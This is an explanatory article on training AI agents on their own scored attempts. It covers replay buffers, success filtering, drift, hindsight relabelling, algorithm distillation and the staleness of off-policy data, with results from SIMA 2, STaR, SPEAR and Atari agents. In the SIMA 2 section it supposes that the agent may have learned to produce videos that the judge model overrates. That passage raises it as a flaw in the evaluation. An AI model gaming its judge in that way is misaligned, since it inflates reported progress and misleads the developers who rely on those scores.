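# Training AI agents on their own exploration: what early, weak policies pass on and how repeated rounds drift

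## How an agent trains on its own experience

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as moving a character in a game, closing a robot's gripper, or writing and running code. Developers can train an agent on recordings of people doing the task. They can also let the agent try the task itself, score its attempts, and use the scored attempts to train its next version. They can repeat this with each new version for as many rounds as they choose. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define the practice by two properties. In this definition, nobody annotates or corrects the data while the loop runs, and each round builds on what earlier rounds produced. The definition allows outside components, such as a separate model that scores the attempts.

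Expert demonstrations are expensive, and for some tasks none exist. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), which introduced a Go program that learned without demonstrations, that they may also limit what an agent can learn. Self-generated data avoid these problems, but their quality depends on the agent. An image classifier's data set is usually collected before training starts, whereas the agent produces its own data as it trains. A weak early version produces weak attempts, and each version determines the data the next one trains on.

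### The loop and its vocabulary

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually written π(a|s), for action a in situation s, and is nearly always a neural network. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt, including its situations, actions and result. The reward is a number that measures how well the attempt went, and the judge is whatever supplies that number. The judge can be, for example, the rules of Go, which determine who won, or a second AI model that watches a video of the attempt. The filter is the rule that decides, based on the reward, which trajectories enter the training data.

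Write π_k for the policy at round k. One round then goes as follows.

1. The policy π_k attempts a set of tasks and produces trajectories.
2. The judge gives each trajectory τ a reward R(τ).
3. A rule forms the data set D_k from the scored trajectories, sometimes together with those of earlier rounds.
4. Training on D_k yields the next policy, π_{k+1}, and the loop returns to step 1.

With the simplest filter, a pass mark c, step 3 reads

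D_k = { τ produced by π_k : R(τ) ≥ c }.

Suppose π_0 attempts 1,000 different tasks and succeeds at 50. Then D_0 holds 50 trajectories, most of them probably from the easiest tasks, because those are the ones a weak policy can solve. The 950 failures have no direct effect on π_1 under this rule, though they would under other rules.

### What the designers still have to choose

The four steps leave open how much old data to keep. Designers can train on only the latest round (replacing), on all rounds so far (accumulating), or on a moving window that drops the oldest data as new data arrive. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared all three on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In their method, expert iteration, a slow tree search looks ahead from a position to find a good move, a neural network learns to imitate the search, and the improved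 network then guides the next search. The replacing version ran for three rounds with 243,000 fresh moves in each. The window version added 24,300 moves a round and trained on the latest 243,000, or ten rounds' worth. The accumulating version kept everything and enlarged its data set by 10% a round. Both versions that kept old data did substantially better than the replacing version, and accumulating did marginally better than the window. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of training on old data from the effect of updating more often, because the replacing version improved its policy only three times while the others did so in many small steps. Anthony and colleagues count more frequent improvement among the benefits of keeping old data.

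AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of Silver and colleagues, trained on a moving window of its 500,000 most recent games. The best version of the program so far generated 25,000 games each round, so a game stayed in the data for about twenty rounds. The program began with random play and produced 4.9 million games in its three-day run. By the end, the random games had long been out of the data and could influence the program only through the network's weights and the later games those weights had helped produce.

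There is also the matter of how to learn from what the filter lets through. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model imitate its successes. The model writes out its reasoning for a question, the judge compares the final answer with the known one, and the model trains only on reasoning that ended in the right answer. They relate this to reinforcement learning, the family of methods that adjust a policy so as to increase its expected reward J. In the notation used here, the basic formula is

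∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇ log π(τ) ],

where E is the average over trajectories that the policy produces, and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make τ more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every failure drops out of the average, and what remains is an instruction to make the successes more likely. Imitating successes is therefore close to a special case of reinforcement learning. If a failure earns −1 instead, the same formula makes the failed actions less likely, and the policy learns from them as well.

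The difference matters most to a weak policy. Under the success-only rule, a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the model stopped improving once it stopped solving new problems. To fix this, they showed the model the right answer as a hint, had it reason backwards from there, and stored the reasoning without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided. AlphaGo Zero doesn't have this problem, because part of its network learns to predict the winner from each position, and positions from lost games are as useful for this as positions from won games.

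Each round of training can start from the latest weights, as in AlphaGo Zero, or from the base model (the network as it was before the loop began), as in STaR.

These choices determine how much of the training data is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version now in training, and how much is off-policy, meaning that it comes from any other version. The version that produced a piece of data is the behaviour policy for that data. Purely on-policy learning can be unstable. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose best-looking action is to move left, so that samples from the left-hand side of the screen dominate its training data. If the preference then switches to the right, the data switch too, and the policy may oscillate or settle on something poor. The paper's agent drew its training batches at random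 from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, which averages over many earlier versions of the policy and reduces the oscillation. Off-policy data can also cause problems, as Lin (1992) had already noticed in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. If an agent has learned to take a good action in some situation, replaying old records of a bad action there may make it underrate the situation, although it would no longer make that mistake. Lin's agents therefore replayed only actions that the current policy still had a reasonable probability of taking.

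### A full example: SIMA 2

In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. It is built on Gemini, the company's family of large AI models. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the agent receives the picture on the screen and acts through keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. Before it began training on its own experience, it had learned from a large body of human gameplay and then from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. The team left ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of this earlier training to see what the agent could learn there on its own.

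In ASKA, Gemini models filled every role in the loop. One, the task setter, used the current state of the game to propose an instruction that the agent could probably carry out. SIMA 2 attempted it. Another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted actions. The SIMA Team had adjusted the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of trajectories, and they counted 50 or more as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. The team do not specify the learning rule or whether each round's data replaced the earlier data or was added to it.

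The team first ran the loop without the task setter, on a fixed list of tasks that included "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu", to separate getting better at known tasks from trying new ones. The initial agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of these tasks. After repeated rounds, the agent scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of recorded play by people with several hours' experience of the game.

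The result is impressive, but the same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training scores and the reported scores. An agent that had learned to produce videos the judge overrates would show the same rising curve as one that had learned the tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, the team measure success in ASKA by detecting text that the game puts on the screen, which does not depend on Gemini's judgment. But they report the gains on the fixed list in Gemini's scores.

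A run with the task setter switched on gives better evidence. The setter received the agent's evaluation results and could steer practice towards weak skills, such as using the unfamiliar crafting menu in the game ASKA. People then instructed the agent step by step through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make or build to advance. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, a result that can be checked in the game without relying on a judge's score of the video.

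The team also ran the loop inside Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates navigable, photorealistic worlds. They trained the agent on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and kept natural scenes for testing. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The improved agent also beat the original on most of the tasks in natural scenes, so it had not merely memorised the scenes in its store. But both sets of tasks mainly involved finding the way to an object, so the result applies mostly to that skill.

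### Where the method came from

The parts of this loop are older than language models. In 1992, Lin trained agents to find food and avoid enemies in a simulated world. The agents replayed remembered steps because some experiences were rare or hard to obtain, and using them only once seemed wasteful. Mnih and colleagues applied replay to deep neural networks with DQN, an Atari-playing agent that stored its latest million frames of play. In 2015, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that the performance of a stronger version deteriorated severely without replay. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) showed that the choice of memories also matters, since DQN did better on 41 of 49 games when it no longer sampled them uniformly. In 2017, expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, added tree search to the loop. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program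 that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. STaR applied the loop to written reasoning in 2022. With it, a model of 6 billion parameters answered 72.5% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that was trained directly on the answers.

### Shift and drift

Each training round deliberately changes the policy's probabilities. Any such change is a shift, and a shift that was not needed for the intended goal is a drift. The same procedure can produce both intended shifts and drift, as a hypothetical example shows.

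An agent in a survival game must fetch water from one of two equally near wells. In 100 attempts, π_0 goes to the north well 40 times, goes to the south well 40 times, and wanders off and fails 20 times. The filter keeps the 80 successes. If training reproduces the kept data exactly, π_1 uses each well half the time and no longer wanders off, which is the shift the designers wanted.

Suppose the next round keeps only ten successful trajectories. Although π_1 favours neither well, ten successes split exactly five and five only about one time in four. If six went north, imitating them gives the next policy a 60% preference for the north well, and the following round starts from there. Nothing corrects the preference, because the judge gives full marks for water from either well. This accumulation of chance shifts over rounds is called drift. If all ten successes in some later round happen to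 go north, and the designers train on the latest round only, the data contain no trips to the south well and the policy almost stops going there. The agent's score stays perfect while the north well has water, and falls if that well runs dry.

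## What weak early attempts are worth as training data

The first rounds of a training loop leave behind a store that consists largely of failures. An obvious objection to training on it is that weak data can only teach weakness. For plain imitation the objection is correct. Imitation adjusts the policy to minimise

L(π) = −Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the stored pairs of situation and action. The policy with the lowest loss takes each action exactly as often as the store contains it. Suppose an early agent stands at a locked door with twenty keys and picks the right one in 5 of 100 attempts. A network that imitates all 100 attempts will also pick the right key about 5% of the time, and repeating the procedure will leave it there, apart from drift.

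But besides the actions, the records show which attempts opened the door, what happened after each wrong key, and how the agent's choices changed over time. A method that uses this information can produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. For instance, training on the five successes alone gives a policy that always picks the right key. Researchers have used early experience in four main ways: copying the rare successes, treating a failure as a success at some other goal, learning how the environment responds to actions, and learning the process of improvement itself.

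### Keeping rare successes

Replay is especially useful for successes that a weak policy may not repeat for a long time. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key before opening a door. The baseline agent, trained only on fresh attempts, often got the key in its best episodes and earned a small reward, but it did not repeat this reliably enough to learn what the key was for.

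They added a replay buffer that holds, for every step of past episodes, the situation s, the action a and the return R, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The agent also learns V(s), an estimate of the return it can expect from s. Self-imitation then minimises

L = −log π(a|s) · (R − V(s))₊,

where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the agent expects a return of 2 and a stored attempt earned 5, the stored action gets a weight of 3. An attempt that earned 1 gets a weight of 0 and has no effect. A second term in the loss raises V(s) towards the better returns, so a stored success loses weight as the agent comes to expect results that good.

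Even one success by a weak agent is sound evidence of what is achievable in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If the agent gets a return of R after action a, the best possible policy could get at least R from there, so any lower estimate is wrong. A poor return doesn't show that the best policy would also do poorly, because a later mistake may have caused it. The argument is weaker where chance plays a large part, since a high return may then reflect luck.

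With self-imitation, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge learned to fetch the key soon after first doing so by accident. It then explored from that point and learned to open the door. The method also improved the baseline's overall performance across 49 Atari games. Oh and colleagues warn that it can do harm when small rewards are easy to reach but collecting them doesn't lead to larger ones, because the agent will keep collecting the small ones.

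In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the original replay procedure to a 32-billion-parameter language model that solved mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model overfitted to the few successes in the buffer, its entropy collapsed, and it stopped exploring before it had learned to use the interpreter well. Their method, SPEAR, therefore gives self-imitation little weight at first and more as training proceeds. It also excludes some tokens from the update if the model is already overconfident about them.

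SPEAR checks old successes against the agent's current standard as well. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. Attempts that beat their group enter the buffer. Before reusing one, Qin and colleagues compute

Ã = R − P₅₀,

where P₅₀ is the median of recent group averages, and they train on the attempt only if Ã is positive. Suppose a shopping agent earns a partial score of 0.5 when its group averages 0.3. The attempt goes into the buffer. Once the median has risen to 0.7, Ã is −0.2, and the attempt drops out of training.

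The headline results for SPEAR overstate what self-imitation contributes, because the method also pays a temporary bonus for using tools or interacting with the environment. The ablation, in which Qin and colleagues added the components one at a time, gives these success rates and accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Model size | Without SPEAR | Self-imitation only | Self-imitation and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
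| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| WebShop (simulated online shop) | 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 32 billion | 67.2 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 32 billion | 55.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 |

Self-imitation alone helped in every ALFWorld and WebShop comparison, where the models initially succeeded less than 15% of the time. It slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2024. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to imitating stored successes that contained many tool calls, which quickly lengthened the model's attempts and made training unstable.

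The bonus addresses a different effect of early weakness. Without it, the 32-billion-parameter model's first programs failed so often, through missing imports or undefined variables, that training led the model to stop writing code and return to reasoning in plain text, even though coding would have helped later. With a permanent bonus, the model made so many calls that it ran out of room to submit an answer, so SPEAR phases the bonus out.

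Group comparison also breaks down when every attempt in a group fails, because all the rewards are then equal. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes n independent attempts, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5% and n = 8, about two in three groups contain no success. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a success buffer, which holds up to three of the model's earlier correct solutions for each problem.

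When all the new attempts at a problem fail, DRIFT draws a stored solution at random and uses it as a hint. The model reads the problem together with the hint and gives its next-token probabilities at each point of a failed attempt. Training then pulls the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with it:

L = Σ_t JSD( π(·|x, y_{<t}) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_{<t}) ).

Here x is the problem, f the stored solution, y_{<t} the failed attempt up to token t, and JSD the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The stored solution affects training only through how the current model processes it, not as text to imitate word for word. Luo and colleagues argue that this reduces the mismatch between old data and the current policy.

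With the full method, the language model Qwen3-8B averaged 79.5% accuracy on four sets of science questions and a tool-use test. Without the success buffer, it averaged 74.9%. Accuracy fell most in biology, from 74.4% to 64.9%, and least in chemistry, from 82.0% to 79.9%. On the tool-use test, progress without the buffer became unstable between training steps 100 and 200, when fresh successes were scarce. This ablation covers only one model, but it isolates the buffer's effect, which the overall comparison with other methods does not. Removing the warm-up stage, during which the model accumulates its first stored successes, reduced the average more, to 71.7%. That stage also trains the model in other ways, so the buffer may not account for the whole difference.

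Old successes can be valuable even when fresh ones are plentiful, because an early version may be better than its successors at particular things. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from Meta's chat models. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) scored them, and the next version trained on the best. Up to version 3, the team used only answers from the immediately preceding version. The models kept improving overall, but some abilities regressed. For example, version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems.

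For later versions, the team added the best samples from all previous rounds. Touvron and colleagues report that this considerably improved performance and addressed the regressions, but they give no figures. Each new version started again from the base model, so it could inherit a skill from version 1 only through the training data. That may explain why the skill faded, although the team did not establish the cause. Having more answers to select from could also have helped, regardless of which round they came from.

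### Relabelling failures

An agent that has never succeeded has nothing to put in a success buffer. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on its failures by changing the goal after the fact. Their policy π(a|s, g) chooses an action a based on both the situation s and a goal g. The reward at each step is 0 if the goal has been reached and −1 otherwise.

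Suppose a robot arm must slide a puck to a mark 30 cm away, and the puck stops at 20 cm. The attempt goes into the replay buffer twice, with the same movements but different goals and rewards:

- Goal 30 cm: rewards −1, −1, −1
- Goal 20 cm: rewards −1, −1, 0

The first copy shows only that these movements missed, while the second is a correct demonstration of how to slide a puck 20 cm. The relabelled copy is accurate because the goal affects only how the robot moves, and the same movements would have sent the puck the same distance whatever the target. After many misses of different lengths, the network can learn how force relates to distance, and so how to reach 30 cm.

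Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem. The agent sees a row of n bits, flips one bit per step, and must match a target row. With 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible rows, so an agent that explores at random will practically never see a reward other than −1. DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games, solved the problem only up to 13 bits without hindsight relabelling, but up to 50 with it. The team then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place an object, rewarding it only for success. Relabelling made this training possible, and the resulting policies also worked on a physical robot.

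Starting with a weak policy is less of a handicap with relabelling, because the relabelled goals adjust to the agent's ability. A weak policy's attempts end close to where they started, so they yield easy goals. As the policy improves, its attempts end in places that are harder to reach, and the goals get harder without anyone designing a curriculum.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions the method makes about the task: each goal has a binary reward, and some function maps any state to the goal that state achieves. For a puck, the function returns the puck's position, but a failed attempt to repair a program has no equally obvious alternative goal. The learning algorithm must also accept off-policy data, because an agent told to aim for 20 cm might have moved differently from one that aimed for 30 cm and fell short.

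Relabelling also cannot supply experience of places the agent never reaches. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance, so an agent with distant goals may go on learning from failures alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues met a version of this problem in the pick-and-place task, where they at first could not train any successful policy. They solved it by starting half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that placing some of the goals on the table and others in the air was enough.

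### Learning from consequences without a reward

Both approaches so far need to know whether an attempt reached some goal, but many environments do not provide this information. A website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on what the environment did next, which is always available.

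They start from expert demonstrations, which consist of situations s_i and expert actions a_i. At each of these situations, the untrained agent proposes K alternative actions. The team carries out each one and records the situation that follows, which produces triples

(s_i, a_i^j, s_i^j), for j = 1, …, K.

An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and receive an error message. That message becomes the training data, without anyone scoring the action. Zhang and colleagues use it in two ways.

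In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the next situation from the current one and the action:

L = −Σ log p_θ(s_i^j | s_i, a_i^j).

In the first stage, the network learns to predict the situations that follow actions, and in the second, the agent imitates the expert's actions. The same weights θ predict situations and choose actions, so the policy can use what the network learns about the environment. The objection about weak data does not apply to the first stage. The loss trains the network to predict the consequence of entering an invalid date, but nothing in the loss makes the agent more likely to enter one. The prediction target comes from the environment, so it is accurate even when the action was poor.

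In self-reflection, the model compares the expert's action with its own alternatives and their results, then explains why the expert's choice was better. It trains on this explanation together with the expert's action, so it still learns to copy the expert and uses its own bad attempts as contrast.

Zhang and colleagues tested both strategies on eight benchmarks, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each strategy got the same number of training steps as plain imitation of the experts, and both beat imitation in every combination of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from 0.6 percentage points on a question-answering task with web search to 18.4 points on WebShop, where world modelling raised the smallest model from 41.8% to 60.2%. Self-reflection did best on tasks with many constraints, raising the 8-billion-parameter model from 17.2% to 32.2% on a travel-planning benchmark.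 On realistic websites the gains were small in absolute terms, and no model exceeded 8.5%.

The advantage was sometimes larger under unfamiliar conditions. In ALFWorld, world modelling added 5.4 points to the largest model's score on familiar kinds of task and 14.8 on unfamiliar ones. This fits the reason for collecting the data. Expert demonstrations rarely show what happens after a mistake, so an agent that only imitates experts has no experience of the situations its own mistakes create.

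The benefit of early experience from a weak policy also carried over into later training. Zhang and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on three benchmarks that do have rewards, using identical settings for every starting point. On WebShop, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.5% when it started from imitation, 89.8% from self-reflection and 91.4% from world modelling. The gap sometimes narrowed during reinforcement learning but never reversed.

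When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions, in the style of STaR, without trying any alternatives, accuracy on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues think the reasons contained invented facts because the model had never seen what the alternatives led to. In another comparison, they used the agent's own actions only as examples of what to avoid, through direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. This reached 53.1% before training collapsed, against 58.6% for world modelling. The agent's poor actions were therefore more useful together with their consequences than as examples of bad choices alone.

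The approach still depends on experts for the situations the agent explores from and the actions it finally imitates. The environment must also let the agent return to the same situation and try something else, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a live website. But the method needs fewer demonstrations. With an eighth of them on WebShop and half on ALFWorld, it beat imitation of the full set. World modelling improved steadily as the agent tried more alternatives per situation. Self-reflection worked best with two to four, partly because larger sets sometimes included other actions that would have succeeded, which weakened the contrast with the expert's action.

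### Learning the improvement itself

The methods above extract good actions or facts about the environment from individual attempts. A whole sequence of attempts also records how an agent got better. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to imitate that process. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks, saved everything each agent did from its first clumsy episodes to its last, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to minimise

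L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t⁽ⁿ⁾ | h_{t−1}⁽ⁿ⁾, o_t⁽ⁿ⁾).

Here n indexes the tasks, o_t is what the agent observes at step t, a_t is the action it took, and h_{t−1} is the history of its earlier observations, actions and rewards, including those from previous episodes. This is ordinary imitation except that the network also sees the history. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the network attempts a new task, its play improves as its own attempts fill the history.

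One of the test tasks, Dark Room, shows why the poor episodes are necessary. An agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It knows its own position and receives a reward when it stands on the goal. In a typical learning record, the agent first wanders and earns nothing, then finds the goal, and in later episodes returns to it more and more directly. To predict these actions, the network must learn to search until it finds a reward and then return to that spot.

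A record of expert play doesn't show how an agent learns to find the goal. An agent that has already mastered its room walks straight to the goal in every episode, because it learned the way in earlier training that the record leaves out. A network that imitates many such experts sees no examples of how to act when the goal is unknown or how to change behaviour after a failure. In a new room, it has nothing to copy that would help it search.

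Laskin and colleagues tested this by training an otherwise identical network on expert episodes alone. The network trained on full learning histories improved through trial and error in all their environments, including a three-dimensional maze that it saw only as images, while the expert-trained network failed to improve this way in most of them. They also started some runs in Dark Room with a history of another agent's play, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained network improved slightly and then stayed near the level of that play. The network trained on learning histories became nearly optimal from every starting point, though it took longer when the initial play was worse.

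The same weak episodes can teach the network either average play or the ability to improve, depending on how much history it sees. If it sees only the present moment, it cannot tell a beginner's actions from a master's, so the best it can do is predict a mixture of the two, as the objection to weak data predicts. In the experiments, signs of improvement appeared once the history covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes.

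The early record does not have to be complete. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode from a learning history, the network learned new tasks from less experience than the original algorithm needed. Each episode it saw was a larger improvement on the one before, so it learned to improve in larger steps. In the main experiments, its final performance was slightly worse than that of the original algorithm, which trained a separate network for each task. All of these tasks were small, because histories made up of long episodes take a lot of compute to process.

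Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, applied the method to simulated robots with longer episodes and had to decide which histories to use. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, improved steadily but slowly, so it left very long records. Two faster algorithms, SAC and DroQ, left shorter ones, but their performance sometimes jumped up and down sharply. Beaussant and Mounsif feared that a network trained on such records would reproduce the instability, so they chose the algorithm separately for each task. They also found that the number of skipped episodes needs tuning. Skipping too many makes learning on new tasks unstable, while skipping too few means training takes more compute and the network may learn new tasks more slowly. They did not measure how the choice of histories affects the result and left that to future work.

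A history can also mislead the network after training. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that learn this way, point out that earlier episodes are good evidence only while the task stays the same. If the goal in Dark Room moved halfway through a run, the agent would keep returning to the old square until it learned to discount the rewards it had found there. Run and Ding therefore argue that tests should measure how well such agents recover after a change, as well as how quickly they learn a fixed task.

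## How old stored experience can be before it misleads training

A stored attempt can mislead training even if the task stays the same, because the policy learning from it changes. The record still shows accurately what followed each action, but an earlier version of the policy chose those actions, and the current version might choose others and reach different situations. The harm depends on how old the data is, how much the policy has changed since the attempt, and how often training reuses the data.

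### Age, distance and reuse

The age, or staleness, of a piece of data is the number of training updates between the policy version that produced it and the version now learning from it. Distance is the difference between the two versions' action probabilities. Reuse is the number of updates that use the same piece of data.

The age of stored data is only a rough guide to how far the current policy has moved from the one that produced them. A policy that has stopped improving may barely change in 10,000 updates, so data of that age can still be almost on-policy. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) note in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that old data may also fit the current policy well if the policy keeps cycling through the same few behaviours. Even newly generated data can be off-policy. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) point out in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* that developers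 usually generate text with one program and update the model with another, and that the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

How often training reuses a batch of data can vary independently of how old the batch is. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 batches of attempts and training then uses each batch once, making one update per batch. The last batch is 999 updates old when training reaches it. If training uses one fresh batch ten times, the data never get older than nine updates, but the policy may overfit to them.

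### Importance ratios, effective sample size and clipping

Training on old data means estimating how the current policy π would do from actions that a behaviour policy β chose. For any quantity f(a), such as the reward after action a,

Σ_a π(a|s) f(a) = Σ_a β(a|s) · [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] · f(a).

The fraction in the brackets is the importance ratio ρ. Weighting each stored action by its ratio makes the average over old data equal, in expectation, to the average the current policy would get. Suppose an old version searched the web before answering in 50% of its attempts, and the current version does so in 80%. Stored attempts with a search get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and those without one get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The correction works only for actions that the old version sometimes took, because the stored data contains no examples of the others to weight.

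The corrected average is also noisier, because a few heavily weighted attempts can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this loss. It estimates how many fresh attempts would give an equally precise average:

ESS = n / (1 + Var(ρ)).

In the web-search example the variance of the ratio is 0.36, so 100 old attempts are worth about 74 fresh ones.

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to relate the value of old data to the distance between the policies. The average of ρ over the old data is always 1, so 1 + Var(ρ) equals the average of ρ². From there,

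E_β[ρ²] = E_π[ρ] ≥ exp(E_π[log ρ]) = exp(KL(π‖β)),

where the inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio and a standard measure of distance between distributions. It follows that

ESS ≤ n · exp(−KL(π‖β)).

In the example, the divergence is 0.19, so the effective number of attempts is at most 82 out of 100. At a divergence of 3, it would be at most 5.

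Small changes in a policy can greatly change the probability of a long text, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 0.5% less likely under the current policy than under the policy that generated the text, the whole text is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, as likely. If each token is 0.5% more likely, the text is about 147 times as likely. Weighting stored texts by these ratios can therefore give a few of them very large weights and the rest almost none.

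GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task, avoids these extremes by weighting each token only by its own ratio. In the first case above, every token would get a harmless weight of 0.995. But this weight ignores how likely the current policy is to produce the text before that token.

GRPO also limits the effect of each token by clipping, a rule it takes from PPO. For a token with ratio ρ_t, training maximises

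min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

The advantage A is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, training can raise the probability of a token from a good attempt until its ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the expression is constant, so the token no longer changes the weights. The same happens below 0.8 for a token from a bad attempt. Clipping therefore stops a token from pushing the policy further once the policy has moved a set distance from the version that produced the token, but it doesn't correct for old data.

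### Buffer size and age in Atari games

Fedus and colleagues measured how the age of stored experience affects training before these questions came up for language models. They tested Rainbow, an improved version of the Atari-playing agent DQN, on 14 games. Rainbow normally stores one million steps and makes one update for every four actions, so the oldest step in its buffer is 250,000 updates old. The team kept the number of updates fixed and changed how many steps the agent played per update, which let them vary the buffer size and the age of the oldest data separately. The table gives the median change in score, in per cent, relative to the standard agent.

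| Steps stored | Oldest data 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9 | −70.0 | −78.1 | −74.9 |
| 316,000 | +12.4 | −57.4 | −73.9 | −76.6 |
| 1 million | +16.9 | 0 | −56.8 | −77.4 |
| 3.2 million | not run | +13.0 | −16.7 | −72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | +28.7 | −54.6 |

With one million steps stored, the score fell by 56.8% when the oldest data could be 2.5 million updates old, and rose by 16.9% when the limit was 25,000. Age alone may not explain the difference, because the agents also played different numbers of steps. The agent with the youngest data had to play ten times as many steps as the standard agent to keep its data that fresh, while the agent with the oldest data played a tenth as many and reused each one ten times as often.

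Three cells of the table reuse data equally, with the same ratio of updates to steps. Across them, the score rose from −31.9% to 0 and then to +28.7% as the buffer grew from 100,000 steps to 10 million, even though the age of the oldest data also rose, from 25,000 updates to 2.5 million. For this agent, the wider coverage of a large buffer helped more than the freshness of a small one. The result depends on the learning rule, since the original DQN gained only 0.1% from a tenfold larger buffer. It began to benefit when Fedus and colleagues trained it on several recorded rewards in a row instead of one reward and an estimate of the rest. This surprised them, because the longer sequences include actions chosen by old policies, and the rule does not correct for them.

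With ten million steps stored, reducing the maximum age of the data from 2.5 million updates to 250,000 raised scores in most games but sharply lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Rewards are rare in both games, and agents that trained only on recent data seemed unable to find them. Success buffers address this problem by keeping the rare successes and discarding other old data.

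### Learning from data that another agent chose

All the data in Rainbow's buffer came from earlier versions of the agent itself. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether an agent could learn as well from another agent's data. They trained pairs of DQN-type agents with the same design but different random starting weights. The active agent played the game and filled the buffer. The passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order, but its own choices never affected the data. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from the data that had worked for the active agent.

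This happens because the passive agent can misjudge actions that its data rarely show. These agents estimate the expected return from each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, and the active agent nearly always goes left. The passive agent sees few examples of going right, so its network may wrongly estimate 12 for that action. It will then go right when tested. An active agent with the same error would go right in training, receive 6 and correct the estimate, but the passive agent gets no such correction. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

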